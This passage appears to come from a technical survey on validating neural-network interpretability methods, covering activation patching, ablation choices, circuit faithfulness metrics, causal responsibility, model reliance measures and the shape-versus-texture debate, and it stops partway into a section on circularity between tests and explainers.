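Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers may patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. If *a* and *b* are the activations on two inputs and *v* is a vector of length 1, patching from *a* into *b* along *v* gives

*b* + (*a*·*v* − *b*·*v*) *v*.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can create a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The value *h*₁ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The output is connected to *h*₂, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant because it is always 0.

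If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activations for 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's output for 5, although neither *h*₁ nor *h*₂ contributes to the output on any ordinary input. The patch works because it transfers some of the variation in *h*₁ to *h*₂.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small using *distributed alignment search*, which looks for the direction whose patch best changes the output in the intended way. The table shows the effect of patching in the opposite order of names. A fall of 100% means the model no longer favours either name on average, and a negative figure means the patch strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

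| Part of the network patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the entire layer had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect, but this should have made no difference if the layer really used the direction. Patching the direction in the residual stream succeeded, and further experiments on the heads that read it confirmed its role.

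In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the removal test would also reject *h*₃, which plainly carries the signal in the small example. The direction of *h*₃ is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

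This objection holds only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled to length 1, the length Makelov and colleagues use to define a patch. After rescaling, the patch gives an output of 5, so *h*₃ passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way as the corresponding part of *h*₃. The small network therefore can't be used to judge the removal test. In GPT-2's MLP layer, where up to 768 of the 3,072 dimensions can affect the output, different directions can get different results.

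Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the measurements. The direction in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Measuring the percentage drop in preference can also exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a consistent shift of this size matters even if it doesn't flip the answer.

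Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. With so little data, the search may find a direction that works only for that pair.

The result for the whole MLP layer is the best evidence that the misleading direction isn't part of GPT-2's ordinary computation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two signals about name order that cancel each other out, but they find it implausible that so many layers would. Even if this one did, it would contribute almost nothing as a whole to the model's reliance on the cue. A researcher who patches one direction should therefore also patch the whole component, and be suspicious if the direction has a much larger effect than the component.

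### Compensation after an ablation

An intervention can also make a component look *less* important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate this with an output

*y* = *x* + *f*,

where *x* normally has the value *u*. The backup *f* is 0 as long as *x* has that value and becomes *u* otherwise. Setting *x* to 0 leaves *y* unchanged, so the ablation suggests that *x* contributes nothing, although it had supplied the whole output.

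They looked for this behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a person plays. For each layer, they compared two effects of an ablation on the logit of the model's top answer. If *z* is the layer's normal activation, *z*′ the replacement, and *m* the normal activations of everything else, these are

total: *Y*(*z*′, everything else reacts) − *Y*(*z*, *m*)

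direct: *Y*(*z*′, *m*) − *Y*(*z*, *m*).

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though removal could also disrupt the layers after it. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally push the top answer down did so less. In the middle of the network, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly added 1 to the logit would seem to add only about 0.3.

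A small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component did nothing in the original run. It does show that the output barely depends on the component once the others have reacted to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues leave open which components should be credited with the answer in such cases.

Later layers also react to earlier ones when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer opposed it less, and some early layers supplied part of what was missing.

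The correction is selective. The next layer almost completely cancelled some directions in a layer's output, while others grew stronger. So a researcher might correctly identify a concept in one layer's output that the next layer then deletes. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, the model used in many of the best-known patching experiments, so experience with GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how newer models react.

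### The choice of replacement values

To ablate a component, a researcher has to replace its output with another value. Zeros remove everything the component contributes, including information that is the same for every prompt. An average over similar prompts keeps this shared information and removes only what varies between them. *Resample ablation* uses the value from one other prompt, which brings in that prompt's details. Random noise, like zeros, can push the network far from its usual states.

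Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for a circuit that other researchers had proposed for the task with Mary and John. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name remains. The circuit originally scored 87%, but with other reasonable settings the score could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. The original hypothesis specified individual connections and word positions, and the settings that best matched it gave a median score well over 100%.

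The score even depended on whether the results were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two ratios, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. The real circuit's score also varied a lot between prompts, so a good average can hide prompts on which the circuit does much worse or much better than the full model.

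Some of this variation arises because different interventions test different things. In the compiled transformer that computes the share of "x", one connection carries information only about each letter's position. Replacing its value with zeros destroys this information, and the network fails. Replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. Researchers already know every weight in this network, so learning more about it can't settle the matter.

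As with edits to the input, reliance depends on the stated change, including the replacement value. Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and averages to find the one that selects the right name. The choice of how to average two ratios has no such justification, so a conclusion that depends on it is weak.

### Maps that do the work themselves

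A component may affect the output through an ordinary pathway without representing what researchers think it does. To test an interpretation, researchers often write a simple algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. For the two names, the algorithm might first record whether their order is ABAB or ABBA and then choose the answer. A trained *alignment map* translates the network's activations into these variables. Researchers then replace a variable's value with its value from another prompt, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two outputs match. The share of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

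Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable, as with text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
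- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The proof shows only that a perfect map exists. It uses complete knowledge of the network and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the researchers also trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out examples. On the task with two names, the maps reached 100% accuracy with language models that still had random weights, although these models can't do the task. The researchers could also align the algorithm with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

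A likely explanation is that a random network's activations still contain enough information to recover the prompt. A flexible map can compute the order of the names itself and then find an activation that gives the required output. Powerful probes have the same problem because they may compute a property that the network never uses.

Linear maps, which most researchers use, came close to perfect alignment only on the trained model that could do the task. Linear maps are therefore more informative, but only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and some networks appear to store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is a partial safeguard. If the map does equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence of what the model learned.

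### Unstated assumptions and free choices

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, read ten papers on the internal workings of networks and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is.

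Two people then classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't contain one. They also judged that 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, treated a good test score as enough to support a causal claim. The raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. A paper has to argue separately that its patch used an ordinary pathway, because a large patching effect can't show this.

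In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how often two competent analysts would reach different conclusions about the same model. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, including the search method, the kind of ablation and the measure of success. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

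Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two of these picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in early layers, and the next most common described a small circuit in late layers. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

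The 73.2% overstates the disagreement about where the computation happens, since some settings select larger circuits. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of those sizes. The searches therefore did better than chance, but not well enough for two analysts to agree reliably even on the rough location.

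Some disagreement is also legitimate if, as Miller and colleagues argue, different ablations answer different questions. That doesn't help a reader who sees one circuit without an explanation of the settings. Mahale tested one model on one task, and just over half of the surviving combinations used the same measure of success, so the percentages may be quite different with other models, tasks or measures.

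**Error bounds for many tests.** Even with fixed settings, a researcher who tests many components will find some impressive effects by chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If each gets a 95% confidence interval, about seven intervals can be expected to miss the true value. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the average effect over a stated set of inputs and interventions as the quantity to estimate. For patching, the score on each input is

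recovery = (patched − changed) / (original − changed),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. In the example with Mary and John, restoring the head gave (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5.

A simple way to keep the overall risk of error at δ is to allow each of *K* components a risk of δ/*K*. If the number of samples is fixed in advance, an interval of ±ε around each average then requires

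*n* ≥ log(2*K*/δ) / (2ε²)

samples per component. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, one head needs 738 samples, and each of 144 heads needs 1,732. Researchers who check the results as they arrive and stop when they look good need a different kind of interval, which stays valid at every point. Asiaee provides these, along with a correction for researchers who concentrate on the kinds of intervention that have already exposed failures.

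In tests on GPT-2 Small, a version that adapts to the variability of the data needed 357 samples to establish that a circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of at least 0.95. A simpler version couldn't establish this with 2,000 samples. But limiting the score hides some of the problems that Miller and colleagues found, because a recovery of 200% counts as a perfect 1. The bounds also hold only for the chosen interventions. In an experiment on a small image classifier, one simplified version of the network matched the original in 99% of tests when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 69% when the chance was 50%.

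Asiaee distinguishes estimating an effect from identifying what it means. With enough samples, a researcher could precisely measure the effect of the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues describe, and still be wrong to conclude that the model uses it.

### When an internal intervention can serve as the validator

A heat map or a list of important words is a claim about the input, so changing the input is usually the more direct test. An internal intervention is useful when one feature of the input is hard to change without altering others. Removing the sentiment from a film review, for example, means rewriting much of the text. If a researcher knew which direction in the activations carried sentiment, they could replace only the component along that direction and check whether the output changed.

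Before using the result as an answer key, the researcher should test the intervention on inputs where a clean edit is also possible:

- The activation should change when the cue changes, and stay much the same when other features change.
- Restoring it should undo most of the effect of editing the cue.
- The result should hold for several replacement values that occur on ordinary inputs.

If these checks succeed, a clear effect is good evidence that the cue matters on similar inputs, and an explainer that gives it no importance should lose marks. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that the cue doesn't matter, because other components may have compensated or information about the cue may have taken another route through the network. It would be unfair to mark an explainer down for highlighting the cue just because the intervention had no effect.

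Patching is a poor way to validate an explanation method that itself uses patching. Many circuit-finding methods ablate connections one by one and keep those whose removal changes the output most. A high score on the same kind of ablation then mainly confirms that the search worked. Distributed alignment search selected the misleading direction in GPT-2 because patching it changed the output, so patching it again can't provide independent support. Testing on new prompts guards against a direction that works only on the original ones, but a dormant pathway may respond to the new prompts too.

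In Miller and colleagues' compiled networks, whether a circuit-finding method agreed with the answer key depended on whether both used the same kind of ablation. Three methods based on resample ablation seemed to make mistakes when the key was made by replacing activations with zeros. All three scored perfectly once the key was corrected to use resample ablation. The corrected key is fairer to those methods, but the perfect scores don't show that they would find the right circuit for a question that calls for replacing activations with zeros.

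Researchers can test the search method more independently on networks whose circuits are known from their construction. To test a claim about a particular model, they can instead use it to predict the model's ordinary behaviour. For example, if a head really makes the model avoid whichever name appears twice, they might predict which mistakes the model will make on sentences that repeat both names, and then check the prediction without patching anything.

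## Partial and redundant reliance

Suppose every X-ray in a data set has either both a metal token (cue A) and a stamped date (cue B), or neither. Patients whose images have both cues are ill, and the others are healthy. A model could combine the cues in several ways and still classify every image correctly. In the table, 1 means a cue is present and 0 means it is absent. Each model's output is the number it computes from the two cues.

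| Model computes | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Add A alone | Shapley value of A | Accuracy after retraining without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

The three removal columns show how far the output falls from its value on an image with both cues. "Add A alone" shows how far the output rises when A is added to an image with neither cue.

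Either cue is enough for the "or" model, so removing one at a time misses its reliance completely, while removing both reveals it. The Shapley value of A, measured from an image with neither cue, is the average effect of revealing A first ("add A alone") and revealing it last ("remove A"). It is 0.5 for three models that behave quite differently. Retraining without A shows no loss for any of the models, even the one that uses only A, because a new model can learn the same task from B.

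### What "partly relies" can mean

The averaging model relies on the token a little on every input. Another model might use the token only when the lungs look ambiguous, in which case the token determines the diagnosis. If half the images with the token are ambiguous, removing it changes this model's output by 1 on those images and by 0 on the rest. The mean effect is 0.5, the same as for the averaging model. But with a cut-off at 0.4, removing the token never changes the averaging model's diagnosis and changes the other model's half the time. A researcher has to look at the effect on each input to tell a small effect everywhere from a decisive effect on some inputs.

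In the "or" model, A makes a contribution that B can replace. In the "and" model, A makes a contribution that needs B. Subtracting "add A alone" from "remove A" separates these cases:

*f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) − *f*(1, 0) + *f*(0, 0).

This is −1 for the "or" model, 1 for the "and" model and 0 for the other two. A negative value suggests redundancy, and a positive one means the cues have more effect together than separately.

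Testing every combination of two cues takes four runs of the model, but ten cues take 1,024, and real images may have more than ten redundant cues. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, an average of about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital. If a model computed the "or" of 36 such cues, removing any 35 of them would change nothing, and the Shapley value of each would be 1/36. A heat map that correctly gave each of these regions a score of 0.03 could look like evidence that the hospital hardly mattered. Researchers should therefore also remove whole groups of cues that carry the same information.

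### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers call cases like the "or" model overdetermination. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) discusses an example in which lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Under the usual legal test, an event is a cause only if the fire would not have happened without it. The fire would have happened without the lightning and also without the match, so neither counts as a cause. Similarly, removing either cue alone from the "or" model shows no effect.

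Halpern and Pearl's definition in *Causes and Explanations* repairs the test by letting us change other facts first. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same argument. Halpern later proposed a stricter rule, under which we may hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under this rule, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause by itself under either rule. Halpern sees separating these two cases as a possible advantage of the stricter rule.

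Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts we have to change before the outcome depends on this one. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote was 11 to 0, five others have to switch before one vote matters, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

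For an image with both cues, each cue has responsibility 1/2 for the "or" model's output and 1 for the "and" model's. Responsibility therefore distinguishes two models whose cues have the same Shapley values. But it doesn't measure the size of an effect, and it can change with the outcome being explained even when the model and the image stay the same. For the averaging model, each cue has responsibility 1 if the outcome is an output of exactly 1, but 1/2 if the outcome is an output of at least 0.5.

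In another of their examples, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Suzy's throw has responsibility 1/2 and Billy's has 0. Chockler and Halpern get this result only by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Without them, the description has the same form as the forest fire example, and both throws count as causes.

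A network could have the same structure, checking for the token first and using the date only if the token is absent. Every test on the inputs would give the same results as for the "or" model. Only an internal intervention could show that the date's pathway is inactive when the token is present, and even that is difficult if ablating the token's pathway immediately activates the date's.

### Reliance across equally good models

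The four models are equally accurate on the original data, so accuracy can't show which of them a training run has produced. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure one model's reliance by giving each case the cue value of another case and comparing the errors:

model reliance = expected loss with the cue switched / expected loss with the original cue.

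A value of 2 means that switching the cue doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that switching leaves it unchanged. The four models make no mistakes on the original data, so their original loss is zero and the ratio is undefined, but the researchers also discuss using the difference between the two losses. If half the images have both cues and the loss is the squared error, switching A adds 0.5 to the loss of the model that uses only A, 0.25 to the losses of the "or" and "and" models, and 0.125 to the loss of the averaging model. The test detects the "or" model's reliance because it includes images of healthy patients, where a switched-in token causes a false alarm.

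This measure is based on the loss, so it can miss a cue that changes many outputs. Suppose a researcher adds hints to exam questions at random, so that each hint is unrelated to the question and the right answer. Switching the hints between questions produces another random assignment, so the expected loss stays the same. Model reliance is then 1, even if the hint often changes the model's answer. The measure shows how much a model's accuracy depends on a cue, but an answer key for explanations also has to include changes in the output.

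Fisher and colleagues consider every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set. For the X-rays with two cues, the set includes a model that uses only B, so the range for A, measured as a difference, runs from 0 to 0.5. Every perfectly accurate model with outputs between 0 and 1 falls within this range, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it uses the token.

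A narrower range of reliance can be informative without access to the model. If even the lowest reliance in the range is high, every good model in the class has to use the cue. Zhou and colleagues created this condition by flipping labels until no network could do well without using the watermark.

Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary system with secret workings that American courts use to predict reoffending. They studied models that predict its scores well and concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them are probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. Computing the range of reliance for neural networks was an open problem when they wrote.

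### The dispute over texture bias

Researchers disagree about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet recognise objects by shape or by texture, such as fur or skin. Their disagreement shows how the choice of measure can determine a finding.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

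The researchers had first tried silhouettes and outlines, but the networks did badly on these, possibly because such images look nothing like photographs. The conflict images keep more natural statistics. The researchers also made them only from objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised separately, so each cue was enough on its own. When they trained ResNet-50 on images with randomly replaced textures, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, as expected.

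In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the conflict images favour texture because the texture also covers the background. A "texture" made of many chairs also contains shapes. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of shapes, which may have influenced them. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, disrupted local shape by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, reduced texture by smoothing away fine detail, and removed the colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

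| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The best argument for their design is that it tests how networks recognise real photographs, in which shape and texture rarely conflict. It can also test colour, and it works for medical and satellite images, which have no obvious equivalent to an image of a cat with an elephant's skin.

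The two results are compatible. A network that goes by texture whenever it recognises one, and otherwise by shape, would choose texture in every conflict yet lose no accuracy when the texture disappeared. Retaining 80% of its accuracy therefore doesn't show that ResNet-50 makes little use of texture, since shape may be taking over. The conflict test can overstate reliance on texture, because a network that gives texture 51% of the weight would choose it as consistently as one that gives it 99%.

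Burgert and colleagues also avoid this problem in a test that suppressed two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and very low when only colour remained. This is better evidence that shape is important, because the network had fewer other cues to use.

However, the suppressions were not equally strong. The researchers measured about 52% of the texture remaining after smoothing and about 18% of the shape remaining after shuffling a 6 × 6 grid. These percentages come from different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that the larger fall in accuracy reflects greater reliance. Shuffling also creates edges that don't occur in photographs.

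**Two replies.** Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the suppressions comparable. They computed a fixed set of image features without using any of the networks under test. Let *J* be the spread between categories in these features divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by a suppression is

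1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images).

One study reduced texture by blurring images and disrupted shape by warping them. At equal levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the smoothing filter and the shuffling, and these changes, rather than the matching, may have reversed the earlier result. With the new operations at fixed settings, before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warp. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under the blur and 72% under the warp. The blur weakens outlines as well as texture, reducing one measure of shape to 57% of its original value. The researchers also fitted their features to the same 800 images on which they measured the damage, keeping up to 512 dimensions. Some of the original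 separation between categories may be overfitting, in which case an operation could score as damaging just because it moved the images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the conflict score because it is a ratio. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When the researchers let CNNs choose from all of ImageNet's categories, the CNNs named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. Most answers matched neither, and the ratio leaves those out.

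Their own test shows pure shapes and pure textures in separate images and scores a network by how high it ranks the right category. ResNet-50 had almost no preference on this test. Its texture score was 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But a different choice of categories could have shifted the balance, because they chose ten that are easy to recognise by shape and ten others that are easy to recognise by texture.

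Both titles are broader than the evidence supports. When ResNet-50 classifies one of the original conflict images by either shape or texture, it usually uses texture. It can also recognise many objects with much of their texture removed. It is still uncertain which cue it relies on more in ordinary photographs, because the answer depends on how researchers suppress each cue. The conflict results would therefore be a poor reason to reject an explanation that ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of a cat mainly by its shape.

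### Reliance as a quantity

Instead of asking which cue wins, researchers can give each model a reliance score for each cue. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, do this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One of their cues is the surrounding scene. They erase an object from a photograph, leave the objects that usually accompany it, and ask whether the missing object is there. For example, they might erase a fork and leave the plate and knife. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited image. A model's reliance is

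*R* = P(wrong answer, misleading cue) − P(wrong answer, control).

The control subtracts errors that any edited image would cause, and it also allows for models that say "yes" to almost everything.

They use reliance to predict which model will make the fewest errors on a new set of images:

predicted error = error on the original images + Σ *Rⱼdⱼ*,

where *dⱼ* is the share of new questions on which cue *j* suggests the wrong answer. Suppose model 1 has an original error of 0.05 and a reliance of 0.40, and model 2 has 0.12 and 0.10. If the scene misleads on 80% of the new questions, the predicted errors are 0.37 and 0.20, so model 2 is the better choice despite its higher original error.

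The predictions are a useful check on the reliance scores because they concern images that the researchers didn't edit. The more a model relied on a misleading word pasted into the image, the more real handwritten stickers tended to mislead it (rank correlation 0.76 over 30 models, and 0.93 over the nine not used to design the score). Reliance on the scene also predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs (0.78 over 18 models). On another set of web images, a model's general tendency to answer "yes" was a better predictor than its reliance.

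In tests on new images from two collections, choosing models by this score instead of by original error lowered the error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third collection it made almost no difference, contrary to Mohammad and Younis's preregistered prediction. The misleading questions led few models to wrong answers there, and the predicted errors were several times too high.

They also acknowledge that the formula assumes the effects of different cues add up. If a model errs only when the scene and a pasted word both mislead it, as in the "and" model, its reliance on each cue alone is 0 and the formula predicts no extra errors. If either cue is enough to cause an error, both reliances are 1, and the formula predicts an impossible error rate of 2 when both mislead on every question. Measuring reliance on pairs of cues would fix this but require more edits.

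### Scoring an explainer on a graded series

A reliance score lets researchers test whether an explanation changes by the right amount as reliance changes. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations only for networks that scored above 0.85 or below 0.1. An explanation method could distinguish those two groups and still produce the same heat map for a network at 0.3 as for one at 0.8. To check for this, a researcher needs a series of models whose reliance rises in steps.

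In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced such a series to study how shortcuts develop. They added one of ten textures to each photograph in CIFAR-10 and varied how often the texture matched the object. With ten kinds of object, the texture would match 10% of the time by chance. They then trained simple classifiers on seven fixed sets of image features. The table shows the averages.

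| Texture matches object in training | Texture chosen in conflicts | Texture chosen when the object is mostly hidden | Accuracy with the texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 9.9% | 23.9% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 35.8% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 29.3% | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 85.5% | 83.7% | 35.6% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the share of conflicts decided by texture rises sixfold, while accuracy without the texture falls by only 3 points. A researcher who used that accuracy as the answer key would see almost no increase in reliance until the last row and give a low grade to an explainer whose scores rose steadily. The conflict column is a better key for the claim that texture competes with the object, and the accuracy column for the claim that the classifier needs the texture.

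The match rate alone does not establish how much a model relies on a feature. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks with a match rate of 10%, texture decided 6.8% of conflicts. After one more pass through data in which texture was highly predictive, it decided 82.7%. Researchers should therefore order finished models by their measured reliance, and train several at each step because reliance can vary between runs.

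Another way to make a series is to vary one model's reliance. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds groups of small trainable updates to a frozen model, for instance one for meaning and another for visual appearance. A written instruction sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each group. Varying the instruction would give an explainer the same underlying model at several levels of reliance. But a gate's setting doesn't measure reliance, so each level would still need a behavioural test. The instruction is also part of the input, so changing it could alter the explanation for reasons other than reliance.

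A researcher could get exact steps by averaging the outputs of two networks, *f*₀, which ignores the token, and *f*₁, which uses it:

*f* = (1 − λ) *f*₀ + λ *f*₁.

Removing the token then has exactly λ times its effect on *f*₁. The drawback is that gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values average in the same way, so any of them that scores the token correctly at both ends of the series is automatically correct in between. Models trained at different levels are a harder test for these methods.

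The simplest score is the rank correlation, across models, between measured reliance on the cue and the importance the explainer gives it. The two don't need a common scale, so this score suits heat maps. Toker and colleagues' order-faithfulness also compares the order of effects, but for concept changes within one model. The example below uses rounded reliance values from the conflict column and invented scores for two explainers.

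| Measured reliance | Explainer P | Explainer Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

P ranks the models perfectly, with a correlation of 1. Q swaps the first two, so its correlation is 0.9. But a user who saw P's score of 0.15 would have little reason to suspect that the cue decides most conflicts. If the scores are meant to be on the same scale as reliance, P's average error is 0.20 and Q's is 0.03. If they aren't, the researcher can use some of the models to learn how to convert an explainer's scores into reliance, then test that conversion on the rest.

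A short series of models is weak evidence even for a ranking, because an explainer that ordered three models at random would be right one time in six. With five models, the chance falls to one in 120.

The answer key also needs a rule for models like "A or B". An explainer that gives A a score of 0 correctly reports the effect of removing A alone, and one that gives it 0.5 correctly reports its Shapley value. Neither should lose marks if its developer has said what the scores measure. An explainer that gives both cues 0 and doesn't report that they are redundant should lose marks if its developer claims it lists everything the output depends on, because removing both cues changes the output from 1 to 0.

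A researcher who wants to separate reliant from non-reliant models can still use thresholds, but should report how many models fell between them and how the explainer scored those models. Dropping these models removes the cases that are probably hardest for the explainer. For instance, if their heat maps look like those of the non-reliant models, a user can't treat a dark patch over the token as a sign that the model ignores it.

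Small differences between mid-range flip rates may be due to chance. With 200 test images, a flip rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If researchers measure two models on separate sets of that size, a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be noise, and an explainer shouldn't lose marks for misranking them.

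## When the test and the explanation method share their errors

An explanation method may agree with the test used to check it because both are right, or because both make the same error. Suppose a network reacts strongly to any grey square. If the explanation method and the test both cover patches of the image with grey, both will indicate that the network relies on whatever was covered, even if it is reacting only to the grey.

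*Circularity* is a dependence of this kind between the errors of the validator and those of the explainer. Their errors are independent if

P(both report reliance) = P(explainer reports it) × P(validator reports it)

holds among the cues that the model uses, and also among the cues that it ignores. We have to check the two groups separately because two accurate methods will agree often anyway. Circularity makes them agree on wrong answers more often than the formula predicts.

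### What shared errors do to the numbers

Suppose researchers test 2,000 cues and the model relies on half of them. The explainer correctly identifies 80% of the cues the model uses and wrongly identifies 30% of those it ignores as used. The validator does the same for 90% and 10%, respectively. In the last column of the table, every false alarm by the validator comes from an artefact that also causes a false alarm by the explainer.

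| | Independent errors | Shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
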